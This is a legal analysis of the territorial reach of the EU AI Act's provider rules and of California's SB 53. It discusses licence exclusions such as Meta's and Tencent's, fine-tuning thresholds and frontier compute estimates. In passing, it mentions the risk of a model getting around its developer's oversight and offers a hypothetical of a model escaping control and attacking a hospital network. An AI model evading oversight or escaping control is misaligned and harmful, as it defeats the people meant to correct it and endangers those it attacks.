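The Texas company developed the model, as the Act's definition of a provider requires. It is less obvious that the Texas company also placed the model on the EU market under its own name, because the São Paulo company decided to launch there.

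The Commission's best argument comes from Article 3(10) (cited in a footnote to paragraph 59), which covers supply for distribution as well as for use. A developer that licenses its model for use worldwide has arguably supplied it for distribution in the EU, even if the first recipient was in Brazil. The exclusion rule therefore has a basis in the Act itself, because a developer that forbids distribution in the EU has not supplied its model for distribution there.

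This reading is strained if the contract does not mention territory and both companies had only Brazil in mind. The developer could also argue that nobody placed the model on the EU market under the developer's name, because the assistant carries the São Paulo company's brand. The Commission would reply that the relevant supply was the one to the developer's customer, which was made under the developer's own name.

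If the developer has excluded the EU, the Commission has a weaker case for treating the São Paulo company as the model's provider. The company launched a product under its own name, but it obtained an existing model rather than developing one or having one developed. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes a company that builds a model into a product as an integrator, which makes it the provider of an AI system.

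The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act. EU courts consider a law's purpose, and without such a rule a model could be used across the EU with no provider responsible for it. But the Commission would be fining a company that does not meet the ordinary meaning of the definition of a provider, so the São Paulo company would have a good defence. If it won, the model might have no provider, because the developer could still rely on its exclusion.

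Teichmann argues that duties should fall on whoever has control, and that developers should bear those that concern a model's design and training. By that principle, paragraph 59 puts those duties on the wrong company. But he also says the Act places obligations on whoever effectively controls the AI's introduction into the EU market. When a customer launches in the EU even though the developer has forbidden it, the customer has that control.

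### Meta's Llama licences

Meta excluded some EU users from its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, ten months before the Commission published paragraph 59. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a worldwide licence but incorporates an acceptable use policy that contains the EU restriction.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* is also worldwide, but the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain those models. Meta attributed the restriction to "regulatory uncertainties" about the AI Act, according to The Decoder.

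Meta's restriction depends on where the licensee is based, whereas paragraph 59 is about where the model may be distributed and used. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may distribute products containing the multimodal models in the EU, and its customers there may use them. Developers in the company's EU office may also work with the models.

The São Paulo company could therefore build its assistant on Llama 4 and sell it in Portugal with Meta's permission. Meta has not excluded the use of the model in systems intended for the EU, so on the Commission's reading Meta would be the model's provider.

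The restriction also covers only multimodal models. When ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether it applied to Llama 3.3 70B, Meta replied that the model was text-only.

Meta added a technical barrier for Llama 3.2. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports a notice on the model repository Hugging Face stating that Meta had disallowed access to the multimodal models in the EU. The barrier helps Meta argue that it did not supply the weights directly to people there, but it does not block products that arrive from elsewhere.

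Meta has since released a multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, under a different licence. Hugging Face (2026) lists the model, released on 10 August, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial restriction.

### Tencent's Hunyuan licences

The Chinese company Tencent wrote an exclusion that comes much closer to the Commission's test. The licence for its image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) opens with the statement that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea", and it expressly covers only a defined territory. Arunderan's forum post *Hunyuan License?* quotes the licence for an earlier video model, which begins the same way.

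This exclusion depends on where a licensee uses the model, so it also restricts companies based outside the EU. The São Paulo company could use the image model in Brazil, but the licence would not allow it to bring a product containing the model to Portugal. The opening does not mention AI systems built on the model, but a licence that does not apply in the EU can hardly authorise anyone to distribute the model there as part of such a system.

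Tencent has dropped the exclusion for its newer language model, Hy3. It released a preview on 23 April 2026 and the full version on 6 July, when it announced that developers worldwide could download and use the model under Apache 2.0 (Tencent, 2026). VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reported that the change removed geographical restrictions that had hindered adoption. In *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, ilintar, a user in the EU, thanked Tencent for listening to feedback.

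Tencent gave up the protection of paragraph 59 for Hy3 when it published the model without restriction. If the preview and the full version came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model. The preview's earlier restrictions would then not stop Tencent from being the provider of Hy3 from July onwards.

### What a valid exclusion might contain

The Commission gives no sample wording in paragraph 59, but a developer that wants to meet the test could write: "You may not distribute the model, or any AI system that contains or uses it, in the European Union. You may not put such a system into service there or allow anyone there to use it." This wording covers AI systems that contain or use the model as well as the model itself, wherever the customer is based.

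The main agreement should contain the exclusion, or at least refer to it where it grants the licence. If one document grants a worldwide licence and another excludes the EU, the arrangement may be contractually valid, but it is easier to dispute that the exclusion is clear. The agreement should also require the customer to impose the same restriction on anyone it passes the model to.

A list of countries where the developer accepts customers is probably not enough. Like Meta's restriction, it limits who can obtain the model directly but not where those customers may sell their products. A contract that permits use only in Brazil is better, although the developer would be safer excluding the EU by name.

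The developer's other statements need to be consistent with the contract's exclusion of the EU. If a sales representative helps a customer plan a launch in Lisbon, the Commission has good evidence that the exclusion was equivocal. The exclusion should also be in place before the customer's product enters the EU, because paragraph 59 refers to a developer that "has excluded" the EU, and adding the clause after the launch cannot undo the model's entry.

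### Documenting a model that someone else trained

Suppose the São Paulo company had built its assistant on the Hy3 preview in May 2026 and launched it in Portugal despite a licence that excluded the EU. On the Commission's reading, the company would have become the model's provider and would have had to document training that Tencent had done.

The company could do some of this itself. With access to the model, it could test what the model can do and how it fails. If Tencent had published both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, the company could estimate the training compute, which is usually proportional to the product of the two. Tencent's July announcement gives a total of 295 billion parameters but not the amount of training data. The company could not describe that data in any detail without Tencent's help.

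Normally the company could ask the model's provider, which must supply information to downstream companies. Teichmann notes that integrators depend heavily on the quality and completeness of that information. But if the exclusion is valid, the original developer is not a provider, so the Act does not require it to tell the integrator anything. The integrator may also be reluctant to ask, because its request would reveal that it had broken the licence.

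The problem is worse for a systemic-risk model. A company that accesses the model through an API does not control the servers or the weights, so it cannot meet the cybersecurity duty without the developer's cooperation.

In practice, the integrator can withdraw the product, switch to a model whose developer accepts EU duties, or negotiate permission to sell in the EU. If the original developer grants permission, it gives up its exclusion and becomes the provider when the permitted product launches. It may therefore charge more for EU rights or refuse to grant them.

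CMS's *General-purpose AI models* advises that a company which builds a model into a chatbot with only modest changes remains solely the provider of an AI system. On the Commission's reading, that is correct if the original developer is the model's provider, but not if the developer has excluded the EU. An integrator should therefore check the licence for territorial restrictions before launch.

### When the developer knows that customers ignore the exclusion

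The guidelines do not address a developer that excludes the EU and then learns that a customer has launched there anyway. Read literally, paragraph 59 protects the developer, because its only test is whether the developer excluded the EU, and if so, the downstream company is the provider. The developer could also argue that the customer made the first supply on the EU market, and that a model can be placed on the market for the first time only once.

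The Commission could answer that an exclusion is not "unequivocal" if the developer never meant to enforce it. The developer's conduct before the launch would be the strongest evidence. If the developer knew of the customer's plans and supplied the model anyway, a court might well decide that the supply was for use in the EU, whatever the contract said.

A developer that learns only later that a customer has brought its model into the EU is in a better position, but the method of supply also matters. With an API, the developer runs the model every time the customer's assistant answers someone in Lisbon, so it can cut the customer off. If it keeps charging for that use instead, the Commission can argue that the developer is now supplying the model in the EU itself.

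A developer has much less control over downloaded weights. It can end the licence and demand that the customer stop using the model, but it cannot remove the files from the customer's computers. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence, for example, lets Meta terminate the agreement for breach, after which the licensee must delete the model. A court should not treat a developer as having abandoned its exclusion of the EU merely because a customer refuses to comply.

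The hardest case involves a developer that publishes weights openly, excludes the EU in the licence and knows that many people there use the model anyway. It could not sue them all, but it could block downloads from the EU, as Meta did for Llama 3.2, and respond when it learns of a commercial product that uses the model there. If it does neither, the exclusion begins to look like a formality. No court has decided how much enforcement is enough, so a developer should keep records of the steps it takes.

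### When a company modifies the model

A company can also become a provider by modifying somebody else's model. The European Commission considers it the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

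If the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10^24 operations stays below the threshold, but one that uses 2.5 × 10^25 exceeds it.

If the modifying company cannot reasonably be expected to know how much computing the original developer used, and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold in the EU rules. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The company that used 5 × 10^24 operations would then become a provider for the same work, because the original developer kept its figure secret.

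The Commission uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of additional data takes more computing. A fixed threshold would therefore cover minor changes to large models but miss major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and that it may change its approach.

This rule fits the Act's definition of a provider better than paragraph 59 does, because a company that retrains a model has developed something. Recital 97 also recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model. But the one-third figure comes from the Commission, not the Act.

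Computing power is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. A short round of fine-tuning might remove a model's safeguards and greatly increase its risks while staying far below the one-third threshold. Teichmann, citing Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, calls the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider one of the Act's most significant grey areas. He suggests considering how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether somebody has adapted it for a high-risk use. The Commission could partly accommodate this because its threshold is only indicative.

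It may also be unclear who modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. The Commission regards control of the weights as a possible factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider modified the model.

A company that becomes a provider in this way needs to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for that class.

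When the original developer has excluded the EU, paragraph 59 makes a company that brings the model in unchanged the provider of the whole model. But a company that first retrains the model, using more than a third of the computing used to train the original, could claim that its duties cover only the modification. That would leave nobody responsible for documenting the rest. The Commission would probably reply that the original model has entered the EU inside the modified one, and that paragraph 59 makes the same company responsible for both.

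If the original developer has not excluded the EU, the Commission could use the same argument against it when someone brings a heavily modified version of its model there. The developer could answer that only a new model, with a new provider, has entered the market. The guidelines do not settle the point, so a developer that wants to stay out of the EU should extend its exclusion to modified versions.

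## Does California's law apply to training that happens elsewhere?

A developer can stay outside the EU Act by keeping its model off the EU market, but most duties under California's SB 53 apply to a company because it trains a frontier model, and the wording does not limit where the training takes place. California courts may read the law more narrowly, because they presume that a state statute governs only events inside California unless the legislature indicated otherwise. The California Supreme Court has not ruled on how this presumption applies to SB 53. Its earlier decisions suggest that SB 53 covers a San Francisco company that trains its models abroad, but not a foreign company with no staff, customers or other connection to the state.

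### Duties that begin with training

The California Legislature set no end date for frontier developer status. A company that deleted its only frontier model last year is still a frontier developer because it "has trained" such a model. If its revenue is also high enough, it must publish a frontier AI framework whether or not it has released anything.

The framework must cover ten subjects, and three concern models that no outsider uses. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally, though the Act does not define extensive use. It must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by staff or outsiders. It must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

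The Act does not set a minimum standard for any of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that developers need only disclose whether and how they assess and manage the risks. But a company must follow the framework it has written, review it every year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The wording leaves a gap at the start of a company's first large training run. The company is a frontier developer from the first day, but its framework applies to its "frontier models", and a model qualifies as one only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have no frontier model until the run was half finished. Waiting until then to write the framework would be unwise, because the Act gives no grace period after the model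 passes the threshold.

A large frontier developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty arises once the company has made an assessment, which it will normally have done if it follows its own framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the summaries by arguing that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

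The ban on false statements does not depend on a release either. Suppose a company that has never sold a model tells a newspaper that its internal model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, although its own tests show that it can. The company has broken the ban unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The duties to report critical safety incidents and to protect employees who raise concerns also apply to a company because it is a frontier developer, but they present separate territorial problems.

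### Deployment and the exception for evaluation

Only the transparency report depends on deployment. A frontier developer must publish it by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means giving a third party access to it, for example by uploading the weights for anyone to download or by selling access through an API. A company that already publishes a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and tests, can put the required information there.

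The definition of deployment excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception covers an outside laboratory that tests for dangerous capabilities, and probably a contractor that helps fine-tune the model. Without it, a developer would have to publish its report before outside testing began, even though a large frontier developer's report must state how far outside evaluators were involved.

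The exception is harder to apply to customers. A bank that tries out a model for a month before deciding whether to buy it is evaluating the model in the everyday sense. The Act does not specify whose purpose counts, but the word "developing" beside "evaluating" suggests that the legislature meant work that helps build or test the model, rather than a customer's trial before purchase. If the bank's staff start using the model for their ordinary work, the exception no longer applies. It also would not apply to a preview whose main purpose was to let selected companies secure their own software.

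A transfer within a corporate group could also cause a dispute. The Act defines "affiliate" only for the revenue test and does not define "third party". If a company in Seoul gives its model to a subsidiary in San Francisco, the Attorney General could argue that the subsidiary is a separate legal person and therefore a third party, so the parent has deployed the model in California. The company would answer that a third party is someone outside the group, which is the more natural reading, particularly since the Act treats internal use separately.

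The exception waives only the transparency report. A large frontier developer that shares its model only with evaluators must still publish a framework and send its summaries.

### Definitions that name no place

The Act's findings refer to Californians and the California economy, but its definitions of "frontier developer", "frontier model" and "deploy" do not mention the state. The "person" or "third party" in these definitions can be anywhere.

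The legislature has been more specific about where other statutes apply. California's training-data law requires the developer of a generative AI system to publish documentation about the data used to train it, but only if the system is "made publicly available to Californians". A company in Seoul that serves only Korean customers can tell from the text alone that it has no duty under that law. A 1968 securities statute prohibits market manipulation "in this state". The state's workers' compensation law, by contrast, expressly covers some workers hired in California but injured elsewhere.

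The Attorney General could cite these examples to argue that the legislature knows how to limit a law to California and chose not to here. A foreign developer could respond that the examples also show the legislature knows how to extend a law beyond California, which it did not do either. The developer's argument is stronger because the presumption against extraterritoriality puts the burden on whoever claims that the law reaches further.

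### The case for worldwide coverage

Besides the Act's plain words, the Attorney General could rely on section 5, which requires courts to construe the Act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". One purpose is to warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which can cross borders. A model that escapes its developer's control in Seoul could attack a hospital network in Los Angeles. The definition of catastrophic risk does not require any of the 50 victims to be in California, or the developer to have released the model.

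The legislature also knew that companies abroad were building powerful models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among its examples of modern frontier models. Business groups that wanted amendments objected that the revenue test would miss small but capable developers, and gave DeepSeek as their example. That objection makes sense only if they assumed that the bill could otherwise have covered a Chinese company. This is weak evidence of the bill's territorial reach, though, because the committee was using "frontier model" loosely to explain the technology, and its analysis does not discuss where the bill applies. DeepSeek also offers its models to people in California, so the bill could cover it without applying worldwide.

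Statements by the Act's author and the governor do not settle whether it applies to training elsewhere. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, says in the committee's analysis that the bill "ensures California continues to lead" on innovation and responsible practices, but he does not mention training elsewhere. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) quotes Governor Newsom's hope that the state would offer a blueprint for AI policies "beyond our borders". The Future of Privacy Forum describes him as presenting the Act as a model for other states. Other governments would adopt such a blueprint for themselves, so his statement fits a law that applies only within California at least as well as one that applies everywhere.

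Baker Botts points out that the Act is not explicitly limited to developers based in California, and expects the state to enforce it against companies that sell AI products there. That prediction is sensible, but it does not address companies that sell nothing in California.

### How California courts apply the presumption

The modern rule goes back to a 1916 case, *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury*, in which a California company had hired a fisherman who was then injured in Alaska. The state's Supreme Court annulled his compensation. It held that a statute applies to events outside California only if the legislature clearly expressed that intention, or if a court can reasonably infer it from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history. (The workers' compensation law now covers some injuries like his because the legislature later wrote that into it.)

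The rule does not protect a company that breaks the law in California and harms people elsewhere. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1999), investors accused a San Jose hardware company and its executives of inflating the share price with false statements. The company argued that only people who had bought shares in California could sue under the securities statute. Justice Marvin Baxter rejected this argument for a five-to-two majority, because the statute regulated the manipulation, which had taken place in California, and not the investors' purchases. The dissent quoted a letter in which one of the statute's drafters warned that "California cannot rule the United States".

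Courts must therefore identify what a statute prohibits before they can decide where it happened. The California Supreme Court did this in *Sullivan v. Oracle Corporation* (2011), a claim for overtime pay by three instructors from Colorado and Arizona who sometimes worked in California. The court held that California's overtime law covered their full days and weeks of work in the state. They also claimed overtime for work in other states, using California's unfair competition law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay them overtime, but the court held that this did not bring the claim under that law. The unlawful act was the failure to pay, not the decision, and the agreed facts did not show that the failure to pay had happened in California.

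*Sullivan* weakens the argument that SB 53's plain words reach training outside California. Like SB 53, the state's unfair competition law uses broad language and doesn't say where it applies, yet the court applied the presumption against extraterritoriality to it "in full force".

The court took a more flexible approach in 2020 in *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.*, where airline crew who lived in California but did most of their work elsewhere wanted pay statements that complied with California law. Justice Leondra Kruger noted that the presumption has a counterpart, under which California statutes normally apply to everything that happens inside the state. When events are spread over several places, each side can invoke one of these presumptions, so neither decides the case. The court looked instead for the connection with California that suited the particular statute. According to Seyfarth's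 *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, it rejected tests based on where the employees lived, received their wages or paid taxes, and on where the employer was located. The pay-statement law applied if employees worked mainly in California or, for crew who did not work mainly in any one state, if they were based there.

Kruger's opinion in a companion case, *Oman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.*, also matters for AI developers. She wrote that an employer from outside California has no general immunity from California law, because a company that chooses to do business in a state must normally follow the law there. But a few hours of work in California did not entitle a New York flight attendant to pay statements under California law. The statute required one complete statement for the whole pay period, and the court did not want California law to control how an employer documents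 work done mainly elsewhere just because the employee briefly worked in the state.

These decisions concern wages and securities, and a court might read a public safety statute more broadly. They are still the best available guide to SB 53.

### Where does a failure to publish take place?

*Sullivan* suggests asking what each of SB 53's duties requires and where the developer failed to do it. The location is hard to identify when a developer fails to publish its framework, because a website is available everywhere. The failure could take place where the managers responsible for publishing work, or where the public goes without the information. The first answer fits the court's decisions better. In *Diamond Multimedia*, the location of the investors did not matter because the company had acted in California. If a foreign company's managers are all in Seoul, the Attorney General would have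 to argue that the failure happened in California because Californians could not read the document there. That argument would allow every state to require every company in the world to publish whatever the state wanted.

The summaries of internal risk differ in that the developer must send them to an office in California, but the office's location cannot show that the Act applies to the developer. One could argue that a failure to file happens in California, where the summary was due. *Sullivan* gives this argument some support, since the court left open whether the unfair competition law might apply if Oracle had underpaid the instructors in California. But the argument is circular, because a developer has failed to file only if the Act already applied to it. If the filing address were enough, a state could extend any law to the whole world by requiring a filing.

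Whether California's law reaches a false statement depends mainly on where the company made it and whom it was addressing. A San Francisco company that misleads customers in Japan is acting in California, as Diamond Multimedia was. *Diamond Multimedia* did not decide the reverse case, in which a company abroad misleads people in California. The Attorney General would have a reasonable claim if the foreign company's executives gave false assurances to California officials or customers. A statement in Korean on a website for customers in Korea would be a much weaker basis for a claim, even though a Los Angeles resident can read it.

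The transparency report is the easiest requirement to tie to a place because deployment, which triggers it, is a definite event. A foreign company that sells access to a customer in Sacramento has deployed its model in California. Being based elsewhere would not exempt the company, as Delta accepted in its own case. If all its customers are in Korea, neither the deployment nor the failure to publish a report has any connection with California.

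| Duty | San Francisco company that trains abroad | Foreign company with no link to California |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Very probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| Send summaries on internal use | Very probably applies | Probably does not apply, although the filing is due in California |
| Make no false statements | Applies to statements made from California | Probably does not apply unless the statement is aimed at California |
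| Publish a transparency report | Very probably applies, even if the customers are abroad | Probably does not apply |

The table assumes that both companies have enough revenue to be large frontier developers.

### A San Francisco company with a data centre in Norway

Suppose a company rents computers in Norway for its training runs, but its managers and engineers work in San Francisco. The engineers write the code, start the run and monitor it from there. On any sensible reading, the company has "initiated the training" in California, and the chips' location in Norway matters no more than the route of a flight attendant's plane. The people who must write the framework and send the summaries are also in California, so a failure to do either would occur there. The Act can therefore apply to this company without having extraterritorial effect.

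The Attorney General would probably win a case over a breach of the framework inside the data centre, although this is less certain than the duty to publish. Suppose the company's framework promises to encrypt all unreleased weights, and technicians in Norway leave a copy unprotected. The company could cite *Sullivan* and argue that the Act does not apply because the breach occurred in Norway. But SB 53 requires the developer itself to implement its framework, and the managers who should have made sure of this were in San Francisco. Their failure to do so would violate SB 53, whereas the decision made in California in *Sullivan* was lawful.

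The company could try to distance itself further from the training by setting up a Norwegian subsidiary with its own engineers. The subsidiary would then be the "person" who trained the model. The Act combines affiliates' revenue, but it does not treat one affiliate's training as another's. If the parent chose the model's design, paid for the computers and ordered the run, it would still have initiated the training in the ordinary sense. If the subsidiary made those decisions, the parent could plausibly deny being a frontier developer.

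In *Oman*, Kruger worried about giving businesses an incentive to move operations out of California to avoid its law while their employees still worked in the state. A court that shared this concern would be reluctant to let a company escape SB 53 by renting computers abroad.

### A foreign company that sells only its older model

The company in Seoul has a strong defence as long as it has no connection with California. But if it sells an older frontier model to Californians and has not deployed its newest one anywhere, it must publish a transparency report for the older model, though not for the newest. It is unclear whether its framework must also cover the newest model, because the law requires the framework to apply to the developer's "frontier models" and does not distinguish those on sale in California from the rest.

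The company could argue that California may ask about the product it sells there but not about a model that has never left Korea. The Attorney General would reply that the Act requires a single framework for the whole company, and that much of that framework concerns models customers never see. *Oman* supports both arguments. The court would not let a slight connection to California determine how a company documents its business elsewhere, but it accepted that the pay statement for an employee based in California covers all of that employee's work, including work in other states.

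By analogy, a handful of customers in California might not bring the newest model into the framework, but a large business there might. The Act contains no such test, so a court would have to create one, as the court did in *Ward*. A company that already sells in California could avoid the dispute by writing a framework that covers all its frontier models.

### Constitutional limits on the wider reading

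The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states and with foreign nations. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct this commerce too much, even when Congress has passed no law. A state law that favours local businesses over outsiders is usually invalid. SB 53 treats all frontier developers alike, so it should face the more lenient test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The California Supreme Court said in *Sullivan* that, under this test, an even-handed law stands unless its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

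SB 53 places a modest burden on a company with over $500 million in revenue, because it mainly requires the company to write and publish documents and follow the rules it sets for itself. Baker Botts warns that a growing number of state AI laws could lead to litigation over their combined burden on interstate commerce. New York copied California's requirements, which weakens that argument for now because a developer can use much the same documents in both states.

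In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a state law merely because it affects business elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban in practice set conditions for farmers in states like Iowa. The producers argued that a law with that effect was almost automatically invalid. The Court rejected this rule and, by five votes to four, upheld the dismissal of their case. The justices disagreed about how to weigh the costs to producers against California's moral and health interests.

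*Ross* would help California much more against a foreign developer that sells its model in the state than against one that does not, because the pork law applied only to meat sold in California. The Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) because, it said, that case concerned an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions outside the state by people with no connection to Illinois. If SB 53 required a company in Seoul to publish a report before selling to a customer in Busan, it would look more like the Illinois law than the pork law.

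Courts also protect foreign commerce more than trade between states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the US Supreme Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the country needs to speak with one voice in foreign trade. That case concerned a tax, so it is uncertain how far it would restrict a disclosure law.

A closer comparison is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which the Court decided based on the President's power over foreign affairs rather than on commerce. California had required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Court struck down the law five to four because it interfered with the President's agreements about Holocaust-era claims. A foreign developer could use this decision if SB 53 conflicted with a definite federal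 policy on foreign AI companies, but not merely because the Act required disclosures about work done abroad.

The constitutional guarantee of due process also limits the law's reach. *Sullivan* quotes the rule that a state may not interfere with the rights of people outside its borders who have "no relation to anything done or to be done within them". A foreign company with no connection to California closely fits that description. A California court would also need personal jurisdiction, which requires the company to have enough contact with the state to make it fair to sue there.

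These limits matter even if no court strikes down any part of SB 53. The California Supreme Court said in *Sullivan* that it would not read a statute in a way that raised serious constitutional questions if the wording reasonably allowed another reading. SB 53 does not specify its territorial reach, so a court could read it to require a connection with California and avoid the constitutional dispute. If a court instead found that the Act did cover the company in Seoul and that this was unconstitutional, section 5 would preserve every application that can stand without the invalid one, so the San Francisco company would still have to publish its framework.

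## Do worldwide compute and revenue make a foreign developer a "large frontier developer"?

A developer in Seoul can be a large frontier developer under SB 53 without any customers in California, because the law counts computing wherever it takes place and revenue wherever a company and its affiliates earn it. However, meeting the definition does not show that California's law applies to the developer. By mid-2025, no developer outside the United States was known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

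### Estimating training compute

Developers often do not publish how much computing they used, so outsiders estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

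Suppose a model has 49 billion active parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 49 billion × 1 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10^23, operations. Training would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens and the state threshold of 10^26 after about 340 trillion.

Kimi Team (2025) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the state threshold. K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 104 billion active parameters (NVIDIA, 2026). Training K3 on the same amount of data would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many, to reach the state threshold of 10^26.

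These figures cover only pre-training, while SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Generating the attempts can take a lot of computing. The statute counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the attempts as well as the adjustments. If the developer of the 49-billion-parameter model used 10^25 operations for pre-training, it would need nine times as many for later training to reach the state threshold.

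A developer's total spending on computing is a poor guide to the size of any one model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, found that final training runs used less than half of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. SB 53 counts the computing used to train a particular model, so separate experiments on smaller models probably do not count.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

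Suppose a retailer in Seoul with $2 billion in revenue downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. If the original developer's compute counts towards the retailer's total, the retailer may be a large frontier developer.

Lawfare illustrates this problem with Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen extensively and might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. That would require the original training and the fine-tuning together to exceed 10^26 operations. But if the compute from the original training does not count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer near-frontier models with little oversight.

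The wording favours the retailer, because a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and the retailer itself used only 10^22 operations. The Attorney General could reply that the threshold expressly counts the original run as well as changes to "a preceding foundation model", which need not be the developer's own. That helps to show that the retailer has a frontier model, but not that the retailer used the computing that went into it. No court has ruled on the point.

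### Foreign developers near the thresholds

Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimated had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Seven came from developers outside the United States.

| Developer | Model | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai (China) | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High precision |
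| Mistral AI (France) | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Zhipu AI (China) | GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Huawei (China) | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Mistral AI (France) | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |

None of the seven reached 10^26. Only two models, both American, had numerical estimates above that level. xAI's Grok-3 was estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26.

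Some of these estimates could easily be on the wrong side of a threshold. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate compute for models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. If the estimate for GLM-4-Plus were 2.2 times too low, the true figure would be 7.9 × 10^25, still below the state threshold, but an estimate five times too low would put the model above it. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out as exceeding it. It did not use benchmark scores to estimate compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when they answer.

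The count is also old, dating from June 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. More recently, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, another xAI model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also estimated that compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer that used 3.6 × 10^25 operations for one model would use 1.8 × 10^26 for a model a year later.

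Chinese developers may not have kept up with that rate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72% to the United States. There are rumours of much larger Chinese runs, and Park (2026), in *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses*, mentions an unconfirmed ByteDance run for a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if that is true, the run's total compute would depend on how many parameters are active and how much data ByteDance uses.

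A developer can also build a capable model without crossing either threshold. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

### Whose revenue counts

The $500 million test counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and the California Legislature did not limit it to revenue from California or from AI. ByteDance's advertising income, Huawei's phone sales and Aramco's oil sales would all count if those companies trained a frontier model.

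An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. This includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. SB 53 does not define control or set a percentage of shares that establishes it. Federal securities rules define an affiliate in nearly the same words and describe control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, contracts or otherwise. A California court might adopt that meaning, but SB 53 does not refer to it.

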